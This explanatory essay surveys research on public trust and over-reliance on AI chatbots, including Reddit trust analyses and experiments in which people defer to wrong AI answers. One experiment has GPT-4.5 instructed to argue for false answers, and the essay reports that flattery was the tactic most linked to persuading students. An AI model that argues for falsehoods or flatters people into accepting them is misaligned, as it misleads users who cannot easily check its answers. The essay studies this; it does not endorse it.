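Online posts have one advantage over surveys because no question prompts the writer. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit communities, dating from the release of ChatGPT to June 2025. Five paid online workers read each post in a sample of 2,690 and marked whether the writer expressed trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. GPT-5.1 then labeled the full collection, classing 31% of the posts as trust, 26% as distrust, 1% as both and 41% as neither.

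Writers mostly judged AI by whether it worked, mentioning competence and reliability far more often than honesty or good intentions. Most writers who gave a reason pointed to their own experience. Software developers, academics and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while members of the general public expressed more distrust, much as in the polls.

The near-balance between trust and distrust is uncertain. Among the posts that people labeled and mostly agreed on, 44% expressed distrust and 36% expressed trust. Trust took the lead only after the software had labeled all the posts. In a test against human labels, the software found only 15% of the posts that expressed both trust and distrust, so the true share of such posts is almost certainly higher than 1%.

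Even perfectly accurate labels of trust and distrust would be weak evidence of how much people rely on AI's answers. One of the study's examples of distrust is a complaint that GPT-4 had become slow and kept returning errors, but someone annoyed by an outage may believe everything the model writes once it is working again. One of its examples of trust comes from a student delighted with a physics cheat sheet, who may or may not have checked the formulas. People who post on AI forums are also younger and more technical than most people, and someone who posts every day is counted many times.

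### What people do when the answer is wrong

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys. To see how people use advice, researchers need to control whether the advice is right.

Before chatbots, psychologists had already studied whether people trust computers' advice too much or too little, with conflicting results. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people sometimes trusted a computer's advice less than they should, which became known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) described algorithm appreciation, in which people rely on a computer's advice too heavily. The advice in such experiments was usually a number or a simple choice, whereas a chatbot can also give arguments for its answer.

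In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", which was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. After each conversation the students learned the correct answer. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about, and the advisor always disagreed with them.

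On that last question, 95% of students adopted the advisor's answer if it had always been right before, 80% did if it had been right half the time, and 61% did even if it had been wrong all four times. The researchers estimated that only about 40% would have changed their answers by chance because they were unsure. With two options and an advisor that is always wrong, the best strategy is to pick the other answer. The students had learned something, since only 35% adopted the bad advisor's answer on the fourth question. More did on the fifth, probably because they were less confident in their own answer.

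The conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Afterward the students were no more accurate on the final question (47% right, compared with 51% before), but their average confidence had risen from 21% to 76%.

When Jones and colleagues stopped telling students the correct answers, students no longer followed a helpful advisor more often than an unhelpful one. Across the four experiments, students who got feedback followed the helpful advisor 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Those without feedback followed the helpful advisor 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, perhaps because two of the later experiments ended on a question the students felt sure about. In the last experiment, people followed the AI more often than a human advisor (83% against 65%), which is closer to algorithm appreciation than to aversion.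 Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success.

The experiments make over-reliance look worse than it would be with an ordinary chatbot. Developers don't usually instruct their models to argue for falsehoods, and a student earning course credit loses nothing by being wrong about physics. The experiments do show that people find it hard to tell from a conversation alone that a fluent advisor is wrong.

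#### When people could say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people with access to AI still admit when they don't know something. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and everyone could decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI model, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its answers were almost always wrong.

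In one experiment, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

People with AI gave fewer correct answers than those without it, so some must have dropped an answer they would have got right. Money helped a little, because participants consulted the AI less often and overrode it more, but they still almost never declined.

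Declining to answer made sense only for people who thought they were more likely to be wrong than right. Someone with a 74% chance of being right would gain about 5 cents per question on average by answering. Participants who had AI and money at stake were about that confident, so answering was reasonable. But their confidence was too high. They were right on 17% of the questions and wrong on about 81%, which cost them more than 6 cents per question, while participants without AI lost a little over 1 cent.

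Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. They had probably used chatbots that were usually right, and it is reasonable to defer to such a tool on questions they would mostly get wrong by themselves. The experiment shows how much harm deferring can do when a question falls outside the tool's knowledge. It doesn't show that people would defer as readily to a chatbot they had seen fail.

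The last experiment showed people the AI's answer automatically, as search engines do with their summaries. Without money at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on someone deciding to consult AI.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar results from Shaw and Nave, who gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and secretly varied whether an optional AI assistant was right. Good advice raised scores, while bad advice lowered them below the scores of people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant made people more confident whether or not it was right. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with little scrutiny and lets it override their own judgment.

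#### The cost of too little trust

These designs are much better at detecting too much trust than too little because they focus on cases where the AI is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined both problems by having participants search for information with a chatbot whose first answer was sometimes wrong. When the answer was right, people who trusted chatbots more did better, because the others sometimes rejected a good answer. When it was wrong, each one-unit rise in the study's measure of trust cut the odds of ending up with the correct answer by about 31%. Neither trusting more nor trusting less across the board would have helped in both cases.

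Outside the laboratory, under-reliance is harder to see, because a person who never asks a chatbot makes no visible mistake. Someone who stopped using ChatGPT in 2025 after it made up a fact may now be missing a lot of reliable help.

### How often are chatbots wrong?

Neither the UK survey nor the Melbourne one measured how often chatbots are wrong about health. Without that error rate, we can't tell whether 67% is too many people to trust chatbots about health, so neither survey can show that the public trusts AI too much.

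An overall error rate wouldn't show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because errors vary so much between models and questions. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about film details that people seldom write about online, so a model trained mostly on online text was likely to invent an answer. The small model in their experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the question about the vehicle in the Italian comedy but were often right about the other films. How reliable AI seems to a person can therefore depend on which model answers, and many free users don't know which one they are using.

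The example also shows why people struggle to guess where the errors are. Questions about the color of a football team's uniform in one film and a character's vehicle in another seem similar, and a model's answers to both sound equally sure. The advice worker described above could judge how much to trust the chatbot only because she knew which subject it was bad at. A patient asking about two drugs may not be able to tell that the model was trained on thousands of pages about one and very few about the other.

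### Distrusting AI and still accepting its answers

In the Melbourne study, 66% of people used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

This is partly because "trust" covers several things. Gillespie and colleagues counted both relying on a system's output and sharing personal data with it as trust. They found that 65% of people thought AI systems could give accurate and helpful output, while 52% thought them safe, secure and ethical. Someone who worries about privacy can truthfully tell a pollster that they don't trust AI and still believe its advice on removing a stain.

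Convenience also matters, and Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust well enough over a better one that is harder to reach. A doctor is more reliable than a chatbot, for example, but harder to reach at midnight. By the checking rule above, it is also sensible to leave many answers unchecked, because a bad film recommendation does little harm. The same habit becomes a problem when the question is about medication.

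People also seem to judge AI in general separately from the answer in front of them. Afterward, the students with the consistently wrong advisor rated how often it had said incorrect things at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and they rated it much less reliable than the other groups rated theirs. They would have looked like skeptics in a poll, but most of them had just taken its advice.

The hypothetical bookkeeper checks every total against the invoices on her desk. But if she searches for a change in the tax rules and an AI summary appears above the links, she may read it and move on. She hasn't decided to trust AI, and may not think of this as using it.

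Beliefs about AI's intelligence may also affect trust. A study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, also described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the acceptance. It also may not apply to engineers; Scott Shambaugh, for example, thinks AGI has arrived but still checks the plot.

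Unlike most people, a programmer has a quick way to find out that an AI's answer is wrong. Jones and colleagues found that a track record affected people's trust only when they learned the right answers. They point out that this seldom happens with dietary, financial or career advice, where results arrive late and have many causes, whereas a programmer's tests fail within seconds if the code is wrong. This may largely explain why most developers in Stack Overflow's survey tie their trust to whether they can check the output. In METR's 2025 trial, however, programmers could learn from tests whether their code worked, but not that AI had slowed them down.
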